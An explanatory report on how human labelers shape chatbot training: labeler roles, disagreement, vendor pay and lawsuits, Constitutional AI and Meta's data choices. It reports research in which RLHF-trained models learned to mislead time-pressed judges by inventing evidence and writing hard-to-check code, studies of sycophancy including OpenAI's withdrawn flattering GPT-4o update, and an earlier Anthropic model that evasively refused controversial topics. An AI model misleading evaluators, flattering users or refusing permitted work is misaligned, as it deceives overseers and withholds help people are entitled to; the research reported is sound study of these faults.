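OpenAI first explained this arrangement publicly in February 2023, after users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased. According to OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), "reviewers" rated possible answers under guidelines it wrote. Some guidelines were specific, such as refusing requests for illegal content, but others, such as avoiding positions on controversial topics, left reviewers to decide what was controversial. OpenAI met with the reviewers weekly to answer questions and clarify the guidelines.

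The company published part of the guidelines and promised to work on sharing demographic information about the labelers. It described any political biases that emerged despite the guidelines as "bugs, not features". On this view, labelers whose politics show up in the model have made a mistake. The statement does not mention the vendors that supplied labelers.

In 2024 OpenAI published a fuller document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* describes it as guidance intended for "researchers and AI trainers" (labelers) working on RLHF. The Model Spec's defaults included being "thorough but efficient" and assuming an objective point of view. A labeler comparing a long answer with a short one would still have had to judge how much detail was enough.

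By March 2026, OpenAI was calling the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). It revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, and explains that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover.

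According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. Labelers and vendors have no authority of their own under this arrangement. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, so anyone grading answers by the Spec now has less guidance on judging tone or length.

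The change may be smaller than the new layout makes it look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. That is a serious gap for labelers, who used to bring their hard cases to OpenAI's chat room.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't yet fully follow it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), the company has acknowledged this and is exploring training methods that would help models absorb the principles. The article compares the approach to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the model's behavior.

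### Three jobs a labeler might have

OpenAI wanted labelers who would make the same choices as its researchers, while Anthropic hoped to learn from labelers' own judgment. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that these are different jobs and that labs rarely make clear which one they are hiring for.

Labelers may be an *extension* of the designers, applying the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, meaning that their decisions bind the lab even when it disagrees. They can have this authority only if they represent the public and the lab agrees to be bound.

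| Labelers' role | Whom to hire | A suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? |

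The roles also call for different responses to disagreement. Suppose six labelers out of ten find a joke offensive. If the labelers are an extension of the lab, the lab's own opinion decides. When its researchers think the joke is fine, the six are wrong, and the lab may replace labelers who keep making that mistake. If the labelers are evidence of public opinion, the finding is that 60% of them were offended, and recording the joke as "offensive" loses that split. If they have authority, a majority vote can settle the matter, and the lab must accept the result. For a factual question, such as a safe dose of medicine, a majority vote helps as long as the voters don't share a misconception.

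Coyne recommends putting these questions to different people. The lab can decide on tone, because the model is its product. It should consult people with medical knowledge about doses, the community about offensive language, and a representative body about political controversies. If Coyne is right, an expert marketplace sells only part of what a lab needs, because a cardiologist, for example, is qualified to check a dose but has no special standing to judge whether a joke is offensive.

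Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. This is hard to dispute, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne's case for classing Anthropic's study as evidence is weaker. It relies largely on the researchers' stated hope for the "wisdom of the crowd", but a few dozen people produced most of the data, and the longer instructions told them which sample answers were good and bad. Coyne does criticize the Slack channel for mixing the researchers' judgments with the labelers'.

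Coyne also suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why labelers so often disagree, since one may be thinking of company policy and another of personal taste. Nobody has tested this on InstructGPT's labelers. All 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but people can understand an instruction differently even when they all find it clear.

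A more serious worry is that a lab can misrepresent the labelers' role. It could tell the public that independent people judged its model when it had hired and corrected those people to match its own views. Some of the blame for a bad answer would then appear to shift to the labelers. A vendor could make this easier by putting another company between the lab and the labelers.

### Is disagreement a mistake?

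Scholars of data labor think the problem goes deeper than unclear roles. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 research papers on labeling and concluded that customers impose their categories on workers. In the process it describes, the customer chooses the labels before a worker sees anything, then measures quality by speed, past accuracy and agreement with others. Workers who can't afford to lose the job learn to give the answer the customer seems to want. A majority vote then removes any remaining dissent, and the result is called "ground truth".

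The review's evidence is strongest where a person's background affects the judgment. In one study it cites, labelers were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. In another, men's ratings of street safety did not capture the risks that women perceived. If most labelers came from one group, a vote among them would record that group's view as fact. But the review covers labeling of every kind and excludes preprints, such as Anthropic's 2022 study. It shows that imposition is common in the research literature, but not how much of it occurs in chatbot training.

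OpenAI never hid that it chose the categories itself. The dispute is over whether this wrongs anyone or the company was only specifying a job. The labs have a decent case for consistency. In 2019 OpenAI couldn't easily tell a labeler who saw things differently from one who was clicking carelessly, and agreement tests were the obvious remedy. A company also has to answer for what its model writes, and Coyne accepts that treating labelers as an extension of the company rightly keeps that responsibility with the company.

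But agreement among labelers trained to agree can hide blind spots they share. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that models should always follow the average labeler. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to labelers from that group.

Much of the disagreement among labelers seems to have causes other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which at least three people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. Labelers' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one for each pair. Errors in the answers, which some labelers may have missed or minded less than others, played a part in only 14% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length was the most common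 cause, at 38% and 44%. In about a fifth of the sampled pairs, the user's request could reasonably mean two different things.

Identifying these causes of disagreement takes judgment, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples separately. Still, the pattern is evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. It also slightly weakens the charge that labs impose their views on labelers, since a lab that overrules its labelers on the length of an answer does them no great injustice, though it may annoy many users.

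Standard training makes this worse by turning a split opinion into a firm preference. Suppose 60% of labelers like a short answer and 40% a long one. The reward model described earlier would fit this with a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer, and training continued until it had found the best balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting, the odds of a short answer would be:

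odds = e^(0.41/β)

With β at 1, the odds would be 3 to 2, the same as among the labelers. OpenAI set β at 0.02 for InstructGPT, which gives odds of more than 600 million to one. Real training stops well before the odds get that high, but it shifts them in the same direction, and the 40% who wanted more detail would rarely get it.

If a lab takes a majority vote before training, the 40% disappear even earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority votes from MultiPref. Where labelers agreed, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning. Where most labelers had called the pair a tie, the figure was still 66%. The model's preferences were also about as strong when labelers were divided as when they agreed. HelpSteer2 had gone further and left the pairs with the most disagreement out of its public dataset.

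As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer rather than a single number. It was noticeably better at telling divided opinion from agreement. Training it required several people's judgments of the same pair, because a lab can't tell from a single label whether another person would have chosen the other answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had usually paid for only one judgment per pair.

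## How do pay, deadlines and job insecurity affect the feedback?

When a lab buys only one judgment of each pair of answers, it relies on one person having read both. Reading takes time, and vendors such as Mercor pay by the hour but set a target time for each task. Journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers have described this work in detail, and researchers have found faults in trained models that hurried labeling might explain. Showing that hurried labeling caused those faults is harder, because careful labelers make some of the same mistakes.

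### Target times and canceled projects

For *You Could Be Next* (2026), Josh Dzieza of The Verge interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, many of them for Mercor. A retail expert's job was to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would get wrong. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. If she had kept taking eight hours but billed only for the target time, her effective hourly wage would have dropped by 56%.

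Mercor tracks hours with software called Insightful, which can mark time as "unproductive" and asks labelers whether they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes, though careful reading involves little typing. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris turned the software off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when he ran over the time target. He had seen colleagues mention in Slack that a tricky task had taken too long, and they were gone the next day. If many people hid their hours like this, Mercor's records would understate how long tasks take, and the short targets would look reasonable.

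Nearly all the workers told Dzieza that demands rose, target times shrank and pay fell as projects went on. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, but the largest pay cut affected thousands of workers. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and had about 5,000 people in its Slack workspace. It invited them to a new project that paid $16 an hour for what workers described as the same job. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at $16.

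Much of the Meta work was tagging videos, which has little to do with alignment. But Business Insider reported that contractors also ranked models against each other, so some of the people affected had been supplying preference comparisons.

High advertised wages don't rule out low earnings. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports offers of $100 an hour or more. But in late 2025 Mercor was paying about 30,000 contractors a total of just over $1.5 million a day, or roughly $50 each. By August 2026 it was paying the same number more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work*, a New York Times story by Lora Kelley. That is about $133 each, or 1 hour and 24 minutes of work at the $95 average hourly wage Mercor advertises. Some contractors earn far more than the average (Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month),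 so others must earn less.

The labs' own methods cause part of this instability. For example, a lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry, orders a batch of data from chemists, then pauses the work to see whether the data helped. When the lab resumes the work, it often wants something slightly different. The new tasks take longer than the vendor estimated, and the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. People across the industry described this cycle to Dzieza.

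Workers at other companies have similar complaints. Labelers who lose their jobs on Surge's platform often get no notice and find no tasks when they log in, which they call "the dash of death". Scale's labelers told Business Insider about pay cuts and long unpaid onboarding sessions. Better pay doesn't necessarily bring more security. In *High pay, chaotic scheduling* (2026), Alex Bitter spoke to four people who trained AI for Uber, which has entered the same business. They said Uber paid more than their previous AI work, but they also described chaotic scheduling and unexplained dismissals.

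### The companies' replies and the court cases

Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Hagberg called contractors' claims about the Meta project "inaccurate", according to VnExpress. Scale told Gazetteer SF that the feedback it receives from contributors is "overwhelmingly positive". Vendors say they use the monitoring software to count hours accurately and catch people who use chatbots.

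Five contractors on OpenAI projects told Business Insider that Handshake had suspended their accounts without warning around the turn of 2026 and withheld pay from four of them. Handshake's support staff told one contractor that the account had broken at least one of three platform requirements, which included having accurate credentials.

The suits against Scale, Surge and Mercor are about whether labelers are employees or contractors. California law presumes they are employees unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Employees, unlike contractors, are entitled to minimum wage, overtime and breaks.

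The case against Scale has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former labeler, sued in December 2024, alleging that Scale took periodic screenshots of labelers' computers and docked their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, Scale agreed to settle for $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. King & Siegel represents workers and is seeking more as clients, so it has reason to treat the settlement as a sign that Scale's case was weak. Scale denies liability, and the settlement doesn't prove the claims. Federal officials also investigated Scale over labor law but dropped the case in 2025.

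Surge has faced a similar suit since May 20, 2025. The complaint accuses the company of deliberately misclassifying labelers for a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm is suing both Scale and Surge. Its *AI Taskers and Trainers* lists complaints from workers who approached the firm, including unpaid training and tasks that paid nothing if the labeler missed the time limit. Clarkson reports no ruling or settlement in the Surge case.

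Mercor had faced three class actions over how it classified workers in the six months before March 2026. In May, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reported a suit on behalf of more than 30,000 workers against a hiring start-up that supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, a description that fits Mercor. The misclassification claims remain allegations. At least seven other suits against Mercor concern a data breach, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026).

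OpenAI improved its labels in 2020 by training labelers, checking their work and talking through disagreements with them. In a California court, supervision that close could help show that the labelers were employees. A vendor that wants to keep its labelers as contractors therefore has a reason to supervise them less, though none of this reporting shows a vendor cutting back on training because of it.

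### Why careful work is hard to pay for

Even a vendor with generous wages and no timers would have trouble buying careful work, because care costs the labeler effort and the buyer can't see it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyze this problem mathematically. In their model, a labeler either reads a comparison carefully and reports a real preference, or flips a coin. If η is the share of comparisons done carefully, and p is the chance that a careful person prefers the first answer, then:

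chance that the labeler picks the first answer = ηp + (1 − η)/2

The lab wants to know η but sees only the labelers' picks. It has no answer key to check them against, since two careful people can prefer different answers. It could wait to see whether the trained model improves, but that result comes late, varies across dozens of tests and reflects everyone's work at once, so the lab can't use it to tell whether a particular labeler was paying attention on a given day.

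Companies usually compare labelers with an expert. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether labelers agree with *themselves*, and show that this can take fewer checks. A made-up example gives the reason. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer the first answer in every pair, and a careful labeler who sees the same pair again always makes the same choice:

| Share of comparisons done carefully | Agrees with an expert | Repeats own answer |
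|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 56.4% | 82% |
| 100% | 58% | 100% |

Even a perfect labeler agrees with the expert only 58% of the time. To separate a labeler who is careful 80% of the time from one who is careful half the time by two standard errors, a lab would need about 1,700 comparisons with the expert but only about 20 repeated questions. The advantage of repeating questions shrinks when people's tastes are similar. If 95% of careful people preferred the same answer, about 50 comparisons with the expert would be enough.

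The expert check therefore works badly when projects keep stopping and starting, because a vendor that keeps replacing its labelers may never find out which ones were careful. Comparisons for WebGPT typically took ten minutes each, and at that rate 1,700 of them take seven weeks of full-time work. Dzieza interviewed a worker named Katya, whose first project Mercor paused two days after she joined and canceled a few days later.

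Repeated questions can also miss labelers who take shortcuts. In the model, a careless labeler answers at random, but a real one might always pick the longer answer and pass every repeat test. A labeler who checks only whether a summary's sentences appear in the source, as OpenAI suspected its labelers of doing in 2019, would also pass. Comparing labelers' answers with an expert's might catch these shortcuts.

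Once a company can measure care, it can pay for it. Liu and colleagues compare a pass-or-fail bonus, with two levels of pay, and a linear bonus that rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe care directly. With n checked answers, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to:

pass-or-fail bonus: 1/√(I × n × log n)

linear bonus: 1/(I × n)

Here I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one checked answer reveals about the labeler's care. Checking 400 answers instead of 100 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under the linear bonus, but only to about 44% under the pass-or-fail one. No other contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear bonus. Intuitively, a labeler who expects to pass comfortably has little reason to take more care, while a linear bonus always pays a bit more for extra care.

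Earlier economic theory favored pass-or-fail contracts, but it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. Labelers can choose any level, for example by reading most of the first answer and skimming the second.

Better monitoring also makes bonuses work better, since doubling the information in each check improves a linear bonus as much as doubling the number of checks. But the theorems assume that a company pays for measured quality. A company that dismisses labelers for missing a target time is using a pass-or-fail contract on speed, and labelers can always go faster by choosing more answers at random.

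Carelessness would also be hard to spot in the finished data, because careful people with different tastes can produce noise too. Liu and colleagues cite research that puts noise above 20% in many preference datasets. A labeler who guesses between two responses still picks the careful answer half the time, so if careless labelers caused all the noise, a 20% noise rate would mean that they guessed on 40% of comparisons.

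### Judges with three to ten minutes

The best experimental evidence on time pressure comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well people can judge a model after RLHF. Participants had roughly three to ten minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could count the participants' mistakes.

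RLHF made the models more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. The trained model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence on the reading task. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the judges' own tests even when it was wrong.

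The judges faced time limits both before and after training, so time pressure alone can't explain the increase. The answers had become harder to check. More time might well have helped, but the main comparison was between models, not between hurried and unhurried judges, so it doesn't show how much of the problem the deadline caused. The time limits also applied to people judging the results, not to a vendor's labelers producing the training data. Still, the experiment shows that RLHF can produce errors that someone with only a few minutes will miss. With stricter target times, labelers would presumably miss more errors that training could exploit.

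*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged strain may shift labelers' preferences in the same direction, which would be worse than adding random mistakes. Suppose rested labelers split evenly between a blunt answer and a reassuring one, but strained labelers choose the reassuring one 70% of the time. If half the labelers are strained, the reassuring answer wins 60% of comparisons. Buying more labels from the same people would only make that 60% more precise. An agreement check might not help either, since it would reward the strained labelers for agreeing with each other.

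So far this is only a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than rank answers. The preference datasets open to outside researchers usually don't show how long a labeler had worked or what they had seen beforehand, and some of the proposed tests would need companies' private data.

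### Labelers who ask a chatbot

When the retail expert's target time fell to three and a half hours, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help her write requests that they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the text sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. The shorter deadline led her to rely less on her own professional judgment, which was what her vendor was selling.

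For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognize AI-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and summarizing is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the estimate can't simply be applied to a vendor's screened experts.

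A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the rate of language model use at around 30%. Asking workers not to use the models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that rate by about half.

These studies looked at written text, which leaves evidence of chatbot use. Such use is much harder to detect in preference comparisons, because a labeler who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict submits only a click, which looks the same as anyone else's. The lab would then be paying human rates for AI feedback without knowing which model provided it.

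### Faults that more time wouldn't fix

Some disagreement remains even when nobody is rushing to grab tasks, as OpenAI's researchers found when they compared summaries themselves.

It is harder to tell why labelers prefer long answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people differ about how much detail they want, but a labeler in a hurry may also take length as a sign of thoroughness because it is easy to see. Training can exploit the preference whatever its cause. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in their experiments. They did not vary the labelers' deadlines, so we can't tell from the result whether the preference comes from hurry or taste.

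With flattery, there is better evidence that poor working conditions aren't the main cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review several studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one, Sharma and colleagues found that, in existing preference data, people were more likely to choose answers that matched a user's views. In another, Shapira and colleagues worked out how training can amplify such a bias. If labelers chose the flattering answer 52% of the time, a model trained with the penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT would favor flattery by about 55 to 1, under the same assumptions as in the example of short and long answers.

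In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Those users were not working to target times or at risk of dismissal by a vendor. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people in which participants rated flattering answers as higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. Raising labelers' pay is unlikely to remove a preference that users share, though instructions that warn against flattery might.

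### Did African labelers teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known theory about labelers' influence on ChatGPT's style concerns its frequent use of words such as "delve". Alex Hern suggested in The Guardian in 2024 that the word came from low-paid labelers in Africa. "Delve" is more common in formal Nigerian English than in British or American English, and technology companies hire many people in Africa to work on AI. If those people wrote answers in their own English, or preferred answers that resembled it, the model could have learned to use the word more often.

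OpenAI's published information about its labelers gives this little support. In its InstructGPT survey, only one of the 19 respondents had an African nationality, Zimbabwean, though the survey doesn't cover everyone who later worked on ChatGPT. The Kenyans who famously worked for OpenAI labeled toxic text and did not write or rank chatbot answers.

Human feedback may still be responsible for some of the vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for words that Meta's Llama model seemed to have picked up from training on human feedback. They imitated the feedback process by asking people to choose between versions of a text, and found that participants systematically preferred versions containing certain words. Training can magnify a small preference, so a model could overuse a word that labelers only slightly prefer.

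In an earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that had become suspiciously common in scientific abstracts and ran a similar experiment. "Delve" was an awkward example, since participants seemed to react to it differently than to the other words, possibly because it was already notorious. Neither experiment isolates African English as a cause. That would require giving the same texts to labelers in Lagos and in Ohio, training a reward model on each group's choices, and counting how often each resulting chatbot uses "delve".

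## Why did labs replace part of human feedback with AI feedback?

Whenever a lab changes its labelers or their instructions, it has to collect the comparisons again. In December 2022, Anthropic published a way to avoid part of that work by writing the rules down and having a model apply them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes using a list of rules, called a constitution, to train a chatbot without human judgments of which answers were harmful, though people still judged which ones were helpful.

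### How Constitutional AI works

The method starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. When a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, this model suggests an app. The researchers then add a prompt telling the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers next prompt it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it produces a version that advises against hacking the wifi.

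The model criticizes and revises its answer four times, basing each criticism on a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then trained a new model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

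The model's criticisms of its own answers were often wrong. In a conversation about shoplifting, it criticized an answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal, though the answer did. The revised answers were still usually less harmful than the originals, and with large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference. The researchers kept the criticism step because it might show some of the model's reasoning.

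The next stage replaces the labeler's click. The newly trained model writes two answers to a provocative prompt. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, both answers and one principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The researchers look at how likely the feedback model is to answer "A" or "B" and scale the two probabilities to add up to 1. If p is the probability of A, the reward model's loss becomes:

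loss = −p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

A human choice is the special case in which p is 0 or 1. If p is 0.7, the loss is smallest when A scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B. If p is 1, training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones. When they had the feedback model reason in writing first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, so they restricted p to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the best-fitting score gap to about 0.41.

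Each graded label also shows how closely the feedback model scored the options, while a labeler's single click shows only which one they picked. However, a model's uncertainty isn't the same as disagreement among people.

Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons by people, so AI feedback made up 57% of the total. Workers from Surge then tested the finished models by chatting with them and picking the better replies. In its acknowledgments, Anthropic credits staff and workers at Surge, Mechanical Turk and Upwork with providing most of the data. The method therefore replaced orders for harmlessness comparisons but not for other kinds of human feedback.

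### Labelers who rewarded evasive answers

Bai and colleagues give four reasons for developing the method. They wanted to use AI to help supervise AI as models became more capable, to stop their chatbot from giving evasive answers, to improve transparency by making its rules readable, and to change those rules quickly, without collecting new labels.

The evasive answers came from Anthropic's earlier work with human feedback. The assistant trained in that work often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable request it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. According to the paper's introduction, "evasiveness was rewarded as a response to harmful inputs by our crowdworkers". The paper later attributes much of this to Anthropic, which had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, and "I can't answer that" is completely harmless.

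This is a documented case of labeling influencing an alignment method, but the labelers' choices resulted from the lab's instructions, and no vendor's business model played a role.

Better instructions for human workers might have solved the problem of evasive answers without AI feedback. Anthropic's new instructions told the Surge workers testing its models to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. But it had trained the human-feedback model on comparisons collected under the old instructions, so the testers were penalizing that model for evasiveness its training had rewarded. The AI-feedback model scored better, but the test doesn't show how a model trained on human feedback collected under the new instructions would have scored.

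AI feedback's advantage in speed is easier to accept. Correcting the labelers' habit would have required a new round of comparisons, while correcting a habit of the feedback model could mean rewriting a few sentences. Anthropic tried this when models trained for too long became harsh with users or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most provocative prompts. Evidently AI feedback can also teach models stock phrases. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

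The method also required a model capable enough to act as the judge. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons for which they had written the preferred answer. When the largest models reasoned step by step, they did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Smaller models did much worse, so even a lab with unhappy labelers and a tight budget would have had trouble using this method in 2019.

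Bai and colleagues bring up labelers' welfare near the end of the paper, not among the four reasons. They suggest that labs may no longer need "an army of human red teamers" for the "rather unsavory work" of provoking models into harmful answers. Their own method relied on 42,496 prompts from people who had done that work.

Anthropic gave the point more prominence in an April 2023 policy memo, *Constitutional AI*. The memo describes the method as "scalable" because it takes far less time and money than human labeling and spares crowdworkers from seeing potentially offensive outputs. It adds that the lower cost gives other developers an incentive to adopt the method.

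### The Kenyan workers who labeled toxic text for OpenAI

Between the paper and the memo, the public learned how bad such work could be. On January 18, TIME published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation of a project at Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data labelers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some of which graphically described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. About three dozen workers in Kenya labeled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

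OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic text, which it later put into ChatGPT to catch such text before it reached users. It confirmed that the work also helped remove toxic material from training data, which, like building the detector, is separate from RLHF.

The workers and the company disagreed about the conditions:

| | TIME's interviews and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
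| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful | Licensed therapists available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. By TIME's figures, the workers took home 11 to 16% of that, whereas Mercor reportedly pays its contractors two-thirds of its revenue. The comparison is rough because Sama's workers were employees, and Sama said its rate also covered benefits, team leaders and infrastructure. Each passage cost OpenAI 45 to 75 cents at the pace the workers reported, or $1.61 at the pace Sama reported.

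All four employees Perrigo interviewed said they had been mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. OpenAI responded that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and counseling, and that it had understood workers could opt out without penalty.

Sama canceled the project in February 2022, eight months early. By then, OpenAI had also begun buying sexual and violent images from the company. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to the request after work began, while OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted child sexual abuse images. Employees told Perrigo that their managers had given them another reason, a TIME story that month about Sama's moderators for Facebook. Most workers moved to other projects and lost a bonus of about $70 a month, and some lost their jobs.

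The OpenAI story appeared a month after the Constitutional AI paper, so it can't have led to that method. It may have encouraged Anthropic to mention crowdworkers' exposure in its April memo, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The memo doesn't refer to TIME or Sama, and Anthropic had already called the red-teaming work unsavory in December.

### OpenAI's case for AI moderation

Seven months after the TIME story, OpenAI cited the strain on moderators as a reason to use its own product. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how a company could use GPT-4 to apply its content rules. Policy experts write a rule and label a few examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning and clarify the rule, repeating this until they are satisfied. The company can also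 use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller filter, a task similar to the one OpenAI had hired Sama's workers to help with.

In its post on using GPT-4 for content moderation, OpenAI claims that the model applies rules more consistently than people, cuts the time needed for a policy change from months to hours, and reduces the "mental burden" on moderators. OpenAI doesn't mention Sama, the outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labeled harmful text for it.

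TIME's documents offer some support for the argument about speed. In March 2022 a Sama worker asked OpenAI whether to label a story as sexual violence when a character's lack of consent later became ambiguous. The document records no reply. GPT-4 would have labeled the story immediately, although someone at OpenAI would still have had to decide the rule.

The argument about welfare is harder to assess. Nobody should have to read descriptions of torture all week, and a model can take over much of the reading. But The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* pointed out that moderators might just lose their jobs. When Sama's managers said they no longer wanted to expose employees to such material, the workers replied that this work was how they provided for their families. OpenAI also stood to gain, because companies would need to buy access to GPT-4 from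 it.

### Meta's labelers write less and judge more

At Meta, labelers first moved to a different kind of work. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta bought demonstrations for the chatbot version of its Llama 2 model. Meta had millions of examples from outside datasets, but many were repetitive or poor. It got notably better results when it set them aside and used far fewer examples, written by labelers through its vendors.

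The choice of vendor could also affect the finished model. Touvron and colleagues at Meta found that data from different vendors and platforms could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". The finding doesn't show whether the vendors differed in whom they recruited, how they trained workers or how they checked quality, and the researchers concluded only that buyers should check the data they receive.

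Meta stopped collecting human-written demonstrations at 27,540. When its researchers compared 180 of them with answers from the model trained on them, the model's were often just as good. Citing the quality of the model's answers, Meta decided to put more of its labelers' effort into preference comparisons, which still needed people to choose between those answers. It eventually collected 1.4 million comparisons, or about 51 for every demonstration.

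Meta also tried to learn more from each choice. Labelers marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and the reward model's loss included a margin m that was larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Suppose the chosen answer already scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes harder to widen the gap. The reward models were still improving as more comparisons came in, which Touvron and colleagues took as a sign that more labels would help further.

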